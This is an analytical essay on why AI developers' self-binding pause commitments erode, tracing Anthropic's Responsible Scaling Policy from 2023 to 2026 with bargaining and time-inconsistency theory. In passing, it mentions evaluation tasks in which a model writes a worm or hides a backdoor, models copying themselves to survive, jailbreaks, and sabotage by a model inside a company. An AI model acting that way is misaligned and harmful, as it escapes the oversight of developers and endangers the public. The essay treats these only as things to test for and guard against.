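# Self-Binding Commitments to Pause or Restrict AI Development, and Why They Erode

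## What is a self-binding commitment, and why would an AI company make one?

A self-binding commitment is a promise an actor makes to try to limit its own later choices, because it expects to be tempted to choose differently. Since 2023, several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have published promises of roughly this kind. They said they would stop or delay if one of their models became dangerous in some stated way before matching safeguards were ready. Such a promise is called a conditional pause commitment, or if-then commitment. It is usually part of a scaling policy or "frontier safety framework", a longer document that links the capabilities of a company's models to the safeguards they require. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It dropped the pause commitment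 in February 2026, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research institute GovAI.

### Developers, models and what a pause could stop

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Few organizations can afford to develop a leading model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

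Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called "weights". This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower data and rewards for good outputs, testing as they go. The company can then deploy the model internally, to its own staff, or externally, to customers who use it through an app or a programming interface. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download, which they cannot undo.

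A promise to pause can apply to any of these points. A company that holds back only the public release can still use the model in-house and train the next one. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by the evaluation group METR, gives the example of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. If the developer could not prevent users from getting that help, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even to its own employees. If it could not prevent thieves from copying the weights, it would have to secure them as well as it could and develop no further models with such abilities until its security improved. SB 53, in AGORA's text, uses "deploy" more narrowly to mean making a model available to a third party, and deals with internal use in separate provisions. A promise "not to deploy" may therefore still allow in-house use unless it says otherwise.

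Most published policies mention stopping, but many don't firmly commit the company to it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that nine of them set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied a stricter test, grading companies on whether they had a clear policy of putting development on hold until controls were sufficient. No company scored above 50%, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less.

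### Tied to the mast

The usual example of self-binding comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Before the ship is within earshot, he has his crew tie him to the mast, stops their ears with wax, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. He expects the song to impair his judgment, so he arranges this in advance. The ropes and the deaf crew restrain him after the song begins, when a promise to sit still would have failed.

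Both sides of the argument over Anthropic's policy used this image. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise scaling policies in 2023 and led the 2026 rewrite as an Anthropic employee, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had made it easy to think it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Semafor repeated the image in its news report. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always kept the power to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. He also doubted that the mast was a good model, because a rigid promise makes the right action harder, rather than the wrong one, if its author misjudged the future.

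This objection has some merit. Ulysses knew where the Sirens were and what their song would do, and the danger ended once his ship had passed. A company writing rules in 2023 had to guess what the dangers, tests and competitors would be several years later. But the objection doesn't defeat the case for binding commitments, because a company that leaves the decision until the time comes will make it with a finished model and rivals close behind, when its judgment is most open to doubt. Karnofsky himself called the worry about motivated reasoning fair as far as it goes.

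A self-binding commitment differs from a plan, which an actor can drop without breaking a promise. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced in 2026, is a plan in this sense. When announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) described the roadmap's contents as public goals that the company would grade itself on, and said they were not hard commitments. A contract has a counterparty who can demand performance or damages, whereas a company issues a scaling policy alone. In a regulation, a state sets the terms and punishes breaches. Regulation and self-binding can overlap, however. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the developer writes the thresholds and may change them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

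Outsiders who call for a moratorium typically want every developer to stop now, whatever the tests show, whereas a company with a conditional pause commitment keeps going until a stated danger appears. The 2023 essay *RSPs are pauses done right* presented the conditional approach as the better kind of pause, in which laboratories stop at set capability levels and resume once they meet safety targets. METR was more guarded. A month after publishing its proposal, it amended the text because some readers feared it was offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, global and reliable pause.

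### Where the if-then idea came from

Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September 2023. A week later METR, then named ARC Evals, published the general case for such policies and credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the thinking. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, later listed Christiano, Karnofsky, METR and the British government as the idea's pioneers. The government had put "responsible capability scaling" on the program of its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Karnofsky set out the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if it needs time to put them in place. By then OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would each write one. A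 November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced a framework.

### Motives that need only a published promise

Much of what companies hoped to gain from these commitments does not require them to be unbreakable. Anthropic's first stated aim was an "internal forcing function", meaning that busy teams will build a safeguard if a launch officially depends on it. The best example is its work against jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into breaking its own rules. To meet ASL-3, the third of its graded sets of safeguards, or "AI Safety Levels", the company needed filters that would block help with chemical and biological weapons. That meant changing production systems, ruling on customers' requests for exemptions, and getting cooperation from partners who serve the models on other platforms. Karnofsky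 believes Anthropic would not have reached the same robustness without something very similar to the RSP. He thinks fear of embarrassment was enough to achieve this without an unbreakable promise. He is judging a project he worked on, though he also has some doubts about whether the goal deserved all the effort it got. He reports that the next level up had no such effect because nobody could see how to reach it.

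The policy also affected staffing. Anthropic's chief executive said in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* that the security, red-teaming and interpretability teams had needed to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time. It is harder to establish whether the promise attracted those recruits. Researchers who fear the technology would plausibly rather join a company that has promised to stop, and critics of the 2026 revision said that people had made career decisions on that basis, but few specifics have come out. To attract candidates, a promise has to look binding when they sign. A company that later abandons the promise loses credibility with future candidates.

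Another aim was to give rivals and lawmakers something to copy. Amodei told the summit that scaling policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. As Karnofsky explains it, legislators will find a safeguard easier to require once several large developers already practice or endorse it. This has partly worked. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic counts that among the RSP's successes. The California legislature copied the duty to have a framework and follow it, but did not itself specify when a developer must stop.

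A company might also make a commitment to discourage legislation, since a government that sees an industry policing itself may feel less need to legislate. The evidence that any company adopted a scaling policy for this reason is indirect, and Anthropic and METR both disclaimed the idea from the start. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), an earlier and broader set of pledges, companies described the terms as temporary, intended to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Observers disagreed about the likely effect of scaling policies. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) predicted that they would help bring about good regulation, while granting that voluntary action was not enough. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) expected the framework to do harm by default. A company that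 did want to prevent legislation would need only a promise that impressed legislators, and real constraints would burden the company while adding little. The existence of a policy therefore doesn't show which motive lies behind it.

### Motives that need a promise that binds

Reassuring outsiders is more demanding, because they cannot check whether a model is safe. They see little of what happens inside the companies, and performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict behavior in use. Even full access may not be enough to show that a model is safe. Once Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It then supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are already available. Outsiders can still ask how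 a company would respond to evidence that its model is dangerous. METR hoped that adopting a scaling policy would be "a strong and reliable signal" of this. The signal is reliable only if a careless company would be unwilling to make the same promise, and a careless company has little reason to avoid a promise it can withdraw without penalty.

The other motive in this group is to guard against future temptation, as Ulysses did. The temptation to continue is greatest when a company has already paid for a powerful model and a competitor is about to release its own. Fear of embarrassment may then be too weak to hold the company to its commitment. Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024 that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. In 2026 he added that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of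 scaling policies. If so, Anthropic gave up little of value when it dropped the commitment. Williams and Freund argue that the loss was larger, because the pledge had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously. But they too had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, which limits how much restraint can be credited to the old commitment.

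### Four ways a promise can weaken

The most visible way for a commitment to erode is for the company to revise its text. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. A revision can tighten a policy as well as loosen it, so the number of versions alone doesn't prove erosion. Judging that requires knowing which terms changed and who had the power to change them.

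A competitor clause lets a company relax its commitment because of what rivals do, without changing the text. The idea dates back to the first scaling policies. METR suggested in 2023 that a developer might continue past its own limits if others' scaling posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted every other remedy. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky's short version for the Carnegie Endowment was much easier to trigger, because a company might stop complying if some actor outside the commitments was close to building more capable models.

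In reinterpretation, a company keeps the text of its commitment but changes how it reads that text, or how it judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. When test results are ambiguous, the company has room to decide that the model has not crossed the threshold. It also has a reason to do so. Williams and Freund point out that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring a higher threshold crossed could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Companies do not always act on this incentive. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections while still unsure that they were necessary.

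Finally, a company may fail to do what it promised. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had not published the framework they had pledged to write. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies also kept earlier voluntary pledges unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. In METR's original example, a company that lacked this last safeguard was supposed to halt further development.

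## What would make such a promise bind?

A promise binds if keeping it is still the company's best choice when the time comes to act. The company can arrange this in advance by making the promise impossible to break or by attaching a penalty to breaking it. Economists developed most of the theory in work on bargaining, central banking and saving.

### Giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain by losing the freedom to give way. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows the buyer would pay more if pressed, so a refusal is not very convincing. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. With the forfeit, any higher price would cost the buyer over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to them.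 A seller who knows about the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

Schelling also pointed out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The $5,000 penalty then no longer binds the buyer, because the release costs less. Betting with many people would help, since bringing them all into the negotiation could cost too much. A company that is allowed to amend its own scaling policy doesn't have to pay anyone to release it.

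The philosopher Jon Elster had a stricter idea of commitment. According to Verbeek (2007), Elster held that an agent commits herself by acting now to reduce the alternatives she will have later, as Ulysses does by having himself tied to the mast. Schelling's bet is a weaker commitment because the buyer can still overpay, although the bet makes doing so more expensive. A policy that its author can amend is at best a commitment of this weaker sort.

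Elster came to doubt that self-binding is common in public life. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he quoted a friend's remark that in politics "people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". He thought this too stark, but closer to the truth about constitutions than his own earlier view. He added that Ulysses had also put wax in the rowers' ears, which kept the people who could untie him from hearing the song. In a company, by contrast, the directors who can amend a scaling policy usually face the same commercial pressures as the executives who want it amended.

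### Why a good plan stops being good

Ulysses expected to lose his judgment, but *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that people can have reason to abandon a plan even if they stay rational and want the same things throughout. In one of its examples, a government encourages research by promising inventors a temporary monopoly through patents, but once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it. In another, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and says it will not protect any that are built. People build there anyway because they correctly expect that the government will find dams worthwhile once the houses exist. In both cases, a plan that is best when made is no longer best when its author has to carry it out, which economists call time inconsistency.

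The formal version has two periods. A policymaker chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and the result for society is S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂). Because people look ahead, x₁ depends partly on the π₂ they expect. By the second period x₁ is fixed, so a policymaker who then picks the best available π₂ ignores how expectations of π₂ affected x₁. That choice matches the original plan only if the effect was zero or made no difference to S. The background paper for the pair's 2004 Nobel Prize describes this problem as the key insight of their article.

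A pause commitment has a similar structure. Researchers join the company, and officials decide how far to trust it, partly because they expect it to stop if its models become too dangerous. By the time such a model arrives, they have already made those decisions, and pausing would only hurt the company. The promise can therefore lose its appeal even if nobody at the company has become greedier or less honest. Kydland and Prescott likewise did not base their objection to discretion on policymakers being "stupid or evil". The parallel is weaker for a company that must keep recruiting and dealing with officials, because breaking the promise would also affect whether later recruits join and how far officials trust it in the future.

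### Signals that are expensive to fake

A binding promise can also show outsiders what kind of company they are dealing with. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard model of a costly signal. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Education does not change their productivity. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

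Less productive workers will skip education if 1 > 2 − y*, and more productive workers will get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, so the employer can identify each worker's type. If y* is below 1, both groups get the education and the employer learns nothing from it.

The same condition applies to a pledge to pause. A company that would pause anyway gives up little by promising to, but one that intends to continue must either pause against its wishes or take the penalty for breaking its promise. If companies can withdraw freely, that difference disappears, which is like setting y* below 1.

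### When a loose rule is better

A company should not necessarily bind itself as tightly as it can. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a person who is tempted to overspend but will also learn later how urgently they need the money. Removing every future choice would be best if there were nothing to learn, and keeping them all would be best if there were no temptation. With both, the right amount of freedom depends on how strong the temptation is relative to how much the person's needs may vary. For example, if urgent need makes present spending twice as valuable as ordinary need does, the best rule allows more spending in urgent cases only if the tempted person still gives the future at least half its proper weight. Otherwise, it gives the same allowance in both cases.

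When a person's needs can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the probabilities of those needs meet certain conditions, the best commitment device is a minimum-savings rule, which requires the person to save a set amount and lets them decide what to do with the rest. The best rule never gives extra room for the most extreme needs, because at that end of the range people would overspend whatever their true needs were. For AI, this suggests fixing a few minimum safeguards firmly, leaving the rest to judgment, and giving companies the least leeway when they say their situation is exceptional.

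Wide uncertainty about AI strengthens the case for flexibility. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models rules for slowing a leading developer, shows how demanding a firm promise can be. It counts a promise as a guarantee only if the promise holds for every level of productivity in safety research that the regulator cannot rule out, so a guarantee has to cover more cases when the regulator knows less.

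A company that has learned something and a company that has given in to temptation will both ask for the rule to change. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Amador and colleagues point out that if outsiders could verify the new information, the parties could simply write it into the contract. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, analyzed the case in which outsiders can check the facts at a cost. If an audit is cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause that an audit can trigger. Halac and Yared had noted earlier that no government budget rule can spell out a response to every shock, and such a clause would ease that difficulty.

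Heavy penalties have a drawback too. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) gives the harm policymakers would suffer from breaking a strong commitment as a key reason they avoid making one. A company that expects to need a way out may therefore sign a weaker pledge, or none.

### One company's choice

Suppose a company has promised to pause and now has a model that meets the condition for pausing. Let H be the harm it cares about avoiding, P the penalty it would suffer for breaking the promise, and G what it would gain by continuing. It keeps the promise if H + P is at least G. If H = 3, P = 8 and G = 10, it pauses because H + P is 11. Without the promise, it would face no penalty and would continue, because H alone is less than G.

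Suppose the company can also rewrite the promise instead of breaking it, and loses only R = 1 by doing so. If it rewrites the promise and carries on, it loses 3 + 1 = 4 and gains 10, so it rewrites. In general, it pauses only if H + min(P, R) is at least G, where min(P, R) is the smaller of the penalty for breaking the promise and the loss from rewriting it. Raising P above R therefore gives the company no further reason to pause.

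| Situation | Cost of going on | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power to rewrite, P = 8 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 10 | Pauses |
| Rewriting costs 1, P = 8 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 10 | Rewrites and goes on |
| Rewriting costs 1, P = 80 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 10 | Rewrites and goes on |
| Rewriting costs 7, P = 8 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 10 | Pauses |
| No power to rewrite, P = 8, tighter race | 3 + 8 = 11 | 12 | Breaks the promise |

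Multiplying the penalty for breaking the promise by ten achieves nothing while the company can still easily rewrite the promise. It can also avoid the penalty by reinterpreting the promise or invoking a competitor clause, though each has its own drawbacks. The numbers are invented, and no real company could measure these quantities so precisely, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact values.

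### How a race raises the gain

The last row of the table has a larger G because a company loses more by stopping when it has competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that share the risk of a catastrophe while competing for a commercial prize. Each improves its odds of winning by moving faster, but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much computing power they put into research, this would take 69 months.

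In Gan's model, a company at racing speed refuses one more month of delay even though it would lower the cumulative hazard, the model's running total of risk, by 0.083. If impatience and disregard for the risk to others were its only motives, the company would refuse the month only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.0075. The contest for the prize accounts for the rest of its unwillingness to wait. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, and took the 18 months from a published scenario, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and do not measure any real company. Adding competitors to the model makes each company race harder, provided that the industry's total danger at a given research effort stays the same.

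Some behavioral evidence supports this. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous move. Executives with lawyers and shareholders may behave differently from players in a game. A theoretical model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) suggests that position also matters for the leader. In its "pacing" pattern, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. A company with a comfortable lead may therefore find it easiest to keep a promise to pause.

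Spending commitments raise G further. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion, many of them running for years, in the eleven months to August 2026. A supplier can usually enforce such a contract in court, so a company in this position has bound itself more firmly to spend on growth than to stop.

### Five tests for a pledge

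The theory gives five questions to ask of any pledge.

1. **Is the trigger defined in advance?** Schelling warned that if nobody has defined a limit objectively, those who would suffer from enforcing it will agree that no one has crossed it. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. It had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. Precision usually means accepting something arbitrary, such as punishing people for carrying weapons because their intentions are invisible. For an AI company this may mean using a test score as a stand-in for danger.

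2. **Can outsiders see it?** They need to see both the promise and what the company did about it. If they would notice only half of all breaches, a penalty of 8 is worth 4 on average, and 3 + 4 falls short of a gain of 10.

3. **Who decides that it was met?** A company that grades its own tests has room for reinterpretation. It also knows more about the model than anyone else, so an outside judge needs access as well as independence.

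4. **Who can change the text, and how quickly?** Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by having new ones take effect only after two years. Such a delay works because a change made today cannot release the model that is waiting today. It would also keep a mistaken rule in force for two years, which is a long time in AI.

5. **What does breach cost?** Schelling observed that corporations have a "right" to be sued, and that this right is valuable because it lets others rely on their promises. Few people can sue over a voluntary pledge, although lawmakers can attach legal penalties to one. The cost also has to be large compared with G at the moment of temptation, which may be far higher than when the company signed.

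A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another, because a company under pressure will look for the easiest way out. A pledge that passes all five could still bind a company firmly to a rule that turns out to be wrong.

### Can reputation punish a rewrite?

Defenders of flexible policies can argue that rewriting a commitment would be as damaging as breaching it if employees, customers and officials treated an unjustified rewrite as a broken promise. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, makes the general case using central banks and fixed exchange rates. Governments could create and abolish such institutions by decree, yet those that had fixed their exchange rates, under the gold standard or the later European Monetary System, often made great sacrifices to keep them fixed. Lohmann attributes this to "audience costs", the penalties that voters, investors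 or other onlookers impose on a government that tampers with the institution. Similarly, a couple who marry in church in front of their relatives cannot later disagree about what they promised, as they could if they had only discussed marriage in a restaurant.

Her theory also allows for learning. From 1973, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a money supply target every year and regularly missed it. It explained each miss to a small audience of specialists who understood the reasons, and its reputation did not suffer. This is the best precedent for a policy that a company may revise for good cause.

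For reputation to work this way with AI companies, people have to notice when a commitment is revised. *Silent Revision* (2026), which measures undisclosed changes in safety frameworks, records a case in which a developer dropped a promise to delete model weights. The developer announced that it was removing hard unilateral commitments in general, but did not mention that one. People must also be able to tell a good reason from an excuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily distinguish this from a change based on learning unless the company publishes its reasons or a change log. Anthropic did explain at length why it removed its pause commitment, so informed readers can judge whether its reasons were good.

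The audience also needs the power to punish. Lohmann found a trade-off between this power and attention to detail: specialists who follow the details have little power to punish a government, while the voters who can remove it follow few of them. The people who read scaling policies closely are mostly specialists. A company's own researchers may be the most promising exception, since they understand the policy and are hard to replace. Investors have more power, but many of them would lose money in a pause and may welcome a rewrite of the policy.

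Finally, the company must expect to need its reputation later. Spence left reputation out of his model because job applicants enter the market too rarely to build one. The leading AI companies deal with the same officials and recruits year after year, so they have more reason to protect their reputations. This reason weakens if executives believe that the next model will decide the race. Schelling proposed dividing large, one-time promises into small ones, so that each side can test the other's good faith at little risk. An AI company could accept short, visible delays at lower levels of danger before any long pause came due. Keeping those promises would show that it can resist a small G, though it might still give in to a much larger one.

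## How did Anthropic's promise to pause change between 2023 and 2026?

Anthropic's promise is unusually well documented because the company publishes each version of its policy with a log of the changes. When it announced the first version in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company was scaling faster than it could put the necessary safety procedures in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, repeats the statement.

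In February 2026 the company replaced this requirement with recommendations for the whole industry, public goals for itself and regular reports on risk. It had loosened parts of the promise and tightened others in three earlier amendments.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The requirement to pause was implicit in two other rules. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to have "containment measures" in place before training a model at a given safety level, and "deployment measures" in place before anyone used it, including Anthropic's own staff. If the measures were not ready, the company would have to wait.

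Containment measures dealt with the danger of merely possessing a model, since a thief might copy it. For ASL-3, they required enough security that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights, and that even states could do so only at significant expense. Deployment measures dealt with misuse. They required that world-class experts be unable to get seriously useful help from the model after trying for at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject.

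Either of two abilities in a model could trigger ASL-3. The first was giving someone trying to cause a catastrophe substantially more help than search engines and textbooks could. Anthropic was still developing tests for that ability. The second was an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help. For this, the company published five placeholder tasks, including writing a simple worm to spread across poorly defended machines and hiding a backdoor in an openly available model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

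Anthropic committed to running its tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It meant the tests to give warning with a margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute, so that it could stop before a model became dangerous.

If a model met a threshold before the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it decided that the tests had been too cautious, it had to write new ones and amend the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the next level, training would not resume until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model was already past that level, the company would lock down the weights and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

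Other terms supported the pause. Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause. It also promised to define the warning signs for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It refused to excuse the dangers of its own models by pointing to those of other companies' language models, saying this would invite a "race to the bottom".

The board of directors could amend these commitments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect most of the board. Anthropic called the commitments its current best guess and said it would probably amend them, but it expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or slightly modifying the tests. It described only one substantial loosening, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent,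 and said it would take that step only in consultation with governments.

### Version 2.0: a written case replaces the set tests

Anthropic's October 2024 amendment kept the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but changed most of the rules for applying it. The table compares the main terms of versions 1.0 and 2.0.

| Subject | September 2023 | October 2024 | Direction |
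|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about a model | Tests chosen in advance | A written case that the model is far enough below the threshold | Mixed |
| Longest gap between checks | Three months | Six months | Loosened |
| Safety margin | Sixfold | Informal forecasts | Loosened |
| Early signs of self-copying | Trigger ASL-3 | Prompt further study | Loosened |
| Ability to automate AI research | A guess at what ASL-4 might cover | A threshold that requires at least ASL-3 security | Tightened |
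| Deployment when safeguards are late | Wait | May continue under interim measures that give equal assurance | Loosened |
| Training when security is late | Pause | Pause for any model at least as capable | Largely unchanged |
| Money for a pause | Manage finances to support one | No such duty | Loosened |
| Outside scrutiny | Publish test results where possible | Also commission a yearly review of procedure and notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 | Tightened |

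It is hard to say whether version 2.0's change to the evidence required strengthened or weakened the policy. Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. This put the burden of proof on the company, which is why it could later activate ASL-3 without being sure that a model needed it. But outsiders lost a fixed standard for checking the result. The board had previously approved the tests as part of the policy. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, made the "ultimate determination" and informed the board and the trust.

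Anthropic's reasons were mostly practical. Its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, and a fixed test might miss a new danger or indicate danger too soon. The three-month testing cycle had made its teams run tests often instead of improving them.

The company also admitted to breaking its own rules. On its updates page, Anthropic listed four cases in which it had not met the full letter of version 1.0:

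- It had finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks without amending the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
- In one subject, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make its policy more flexible. A three-day delay is trivial, and few companies would have disclosed it voluntarily. Still, Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by doubling the interval, and to the missing margin by no longer requiring one. To an outsider, this would look much the same as a company removing rules simply because it found them inconvenient.

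Anthropic dropped the financial duty without listing the change in its changelog. Version 2.0 only required it to prepare procedures for a pause and warn "internal stakeholders" that one might happen. The old duty would have mattered more as the company grew, because the long-term computing contracts it has since signed make stopping much more expensive.

### Two amendments in the spring of 2025

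With version 2.1, in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This loosened the policy by removing a second condition for a pause, since Anthropic was previously not supposed to train an ASL-3 model if it could not say what ASL-4 danger looked like.

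The same amendment also tightened and clarified the policy. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and separated the ability to do an entry-level AI researcher's job from the ability to speed up the whole field. Anthropic therefore described some of the next dangers in advance, but it never did the same for the safeguards, and in February 2026 it still called its higher safety levels "largely undefined".

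Readers could easily have missed the dropped promise. On its updates page, Anthropic describes version 2.1 as a set of minor updates and mentions the new duty to reconsider thresholds, but not the promise it replaced. The company disclosed the removal only in the changelog at the end of the policy.

In version 2.2, released in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.0 had required protection against theft by employees, except for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against theft by any insider working for a state or any "sophisticated" insider, which Anthropic defined as anyone who has persistent access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

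Anthropic argued that these dangers did not call for such protection. It thought a biological catastrophe was most likely to come from many people using an unguarded model, and that people were more likely to get such a model through a jailbreak that works on every question than through theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing the weights, and that the main worry in AI research was sabotage by a model inside the company. The argument has some force, but a single thief could publish the weights, which would also give many people an unguarded model.

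The change was harder to trust because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard shortly before having to meet it, in the same month it activated the standard. Anthropic may have learned something about the threat, or it may have been unable to meet the old wording in time, and the published explanation is consistent with both.

### Version 3.0 removes the unilateral pause

By early 2026 the thresholds were becoming hard to apply. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling out this ability was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

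Version 3.0 has a table with four kinds of dangerous ability: helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, helping expert teams make new ones, having the opportunity to sabotage high-stakes work, and automating research. The table has no row for radiological or nuclear weapons, which the earlier thresholds had covered. Beside each ability, Anthropic set out what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following the recommendations for the industry.

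The gap between the two columns is wider for more dangerous AI. For known types of weapon, Anthropic firmly promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, and expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. For AI that can automate the work of leading research teams, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody could use the model to cause a catastrophe, not even users backed by powerful states or employees with the highest level of access. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to run experimental security projects, keep complete records of its AI development, check Claude's behavior systematically, improve its attempts to break its own safeguards, and publish reports with outside review. It says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

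This was by far the largest loosening. Previously, Anthropic had to stop if it crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. Crossing a threshold is no longer enough to require a stop, and the remaining promise to delay depends on what competitors are doing.

The new structure partly resembles the minimum-savings rule of Amador and colleagues, since Anthropic has set a minimum and kept discretion above it. But that rule gives no extra discretion for the most extreme needs, whereas Anthropic has kept the most discretion for its most powerful models.

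### Public goals and Risk Reports

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, is meant to preserve the internal pressure that Anthropic considers the old policy's main success. One goal is to find more weaknesses in the company's safeguards than the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty program do together. Another is to publish proposals for regulation that gets stricter as risks increase.

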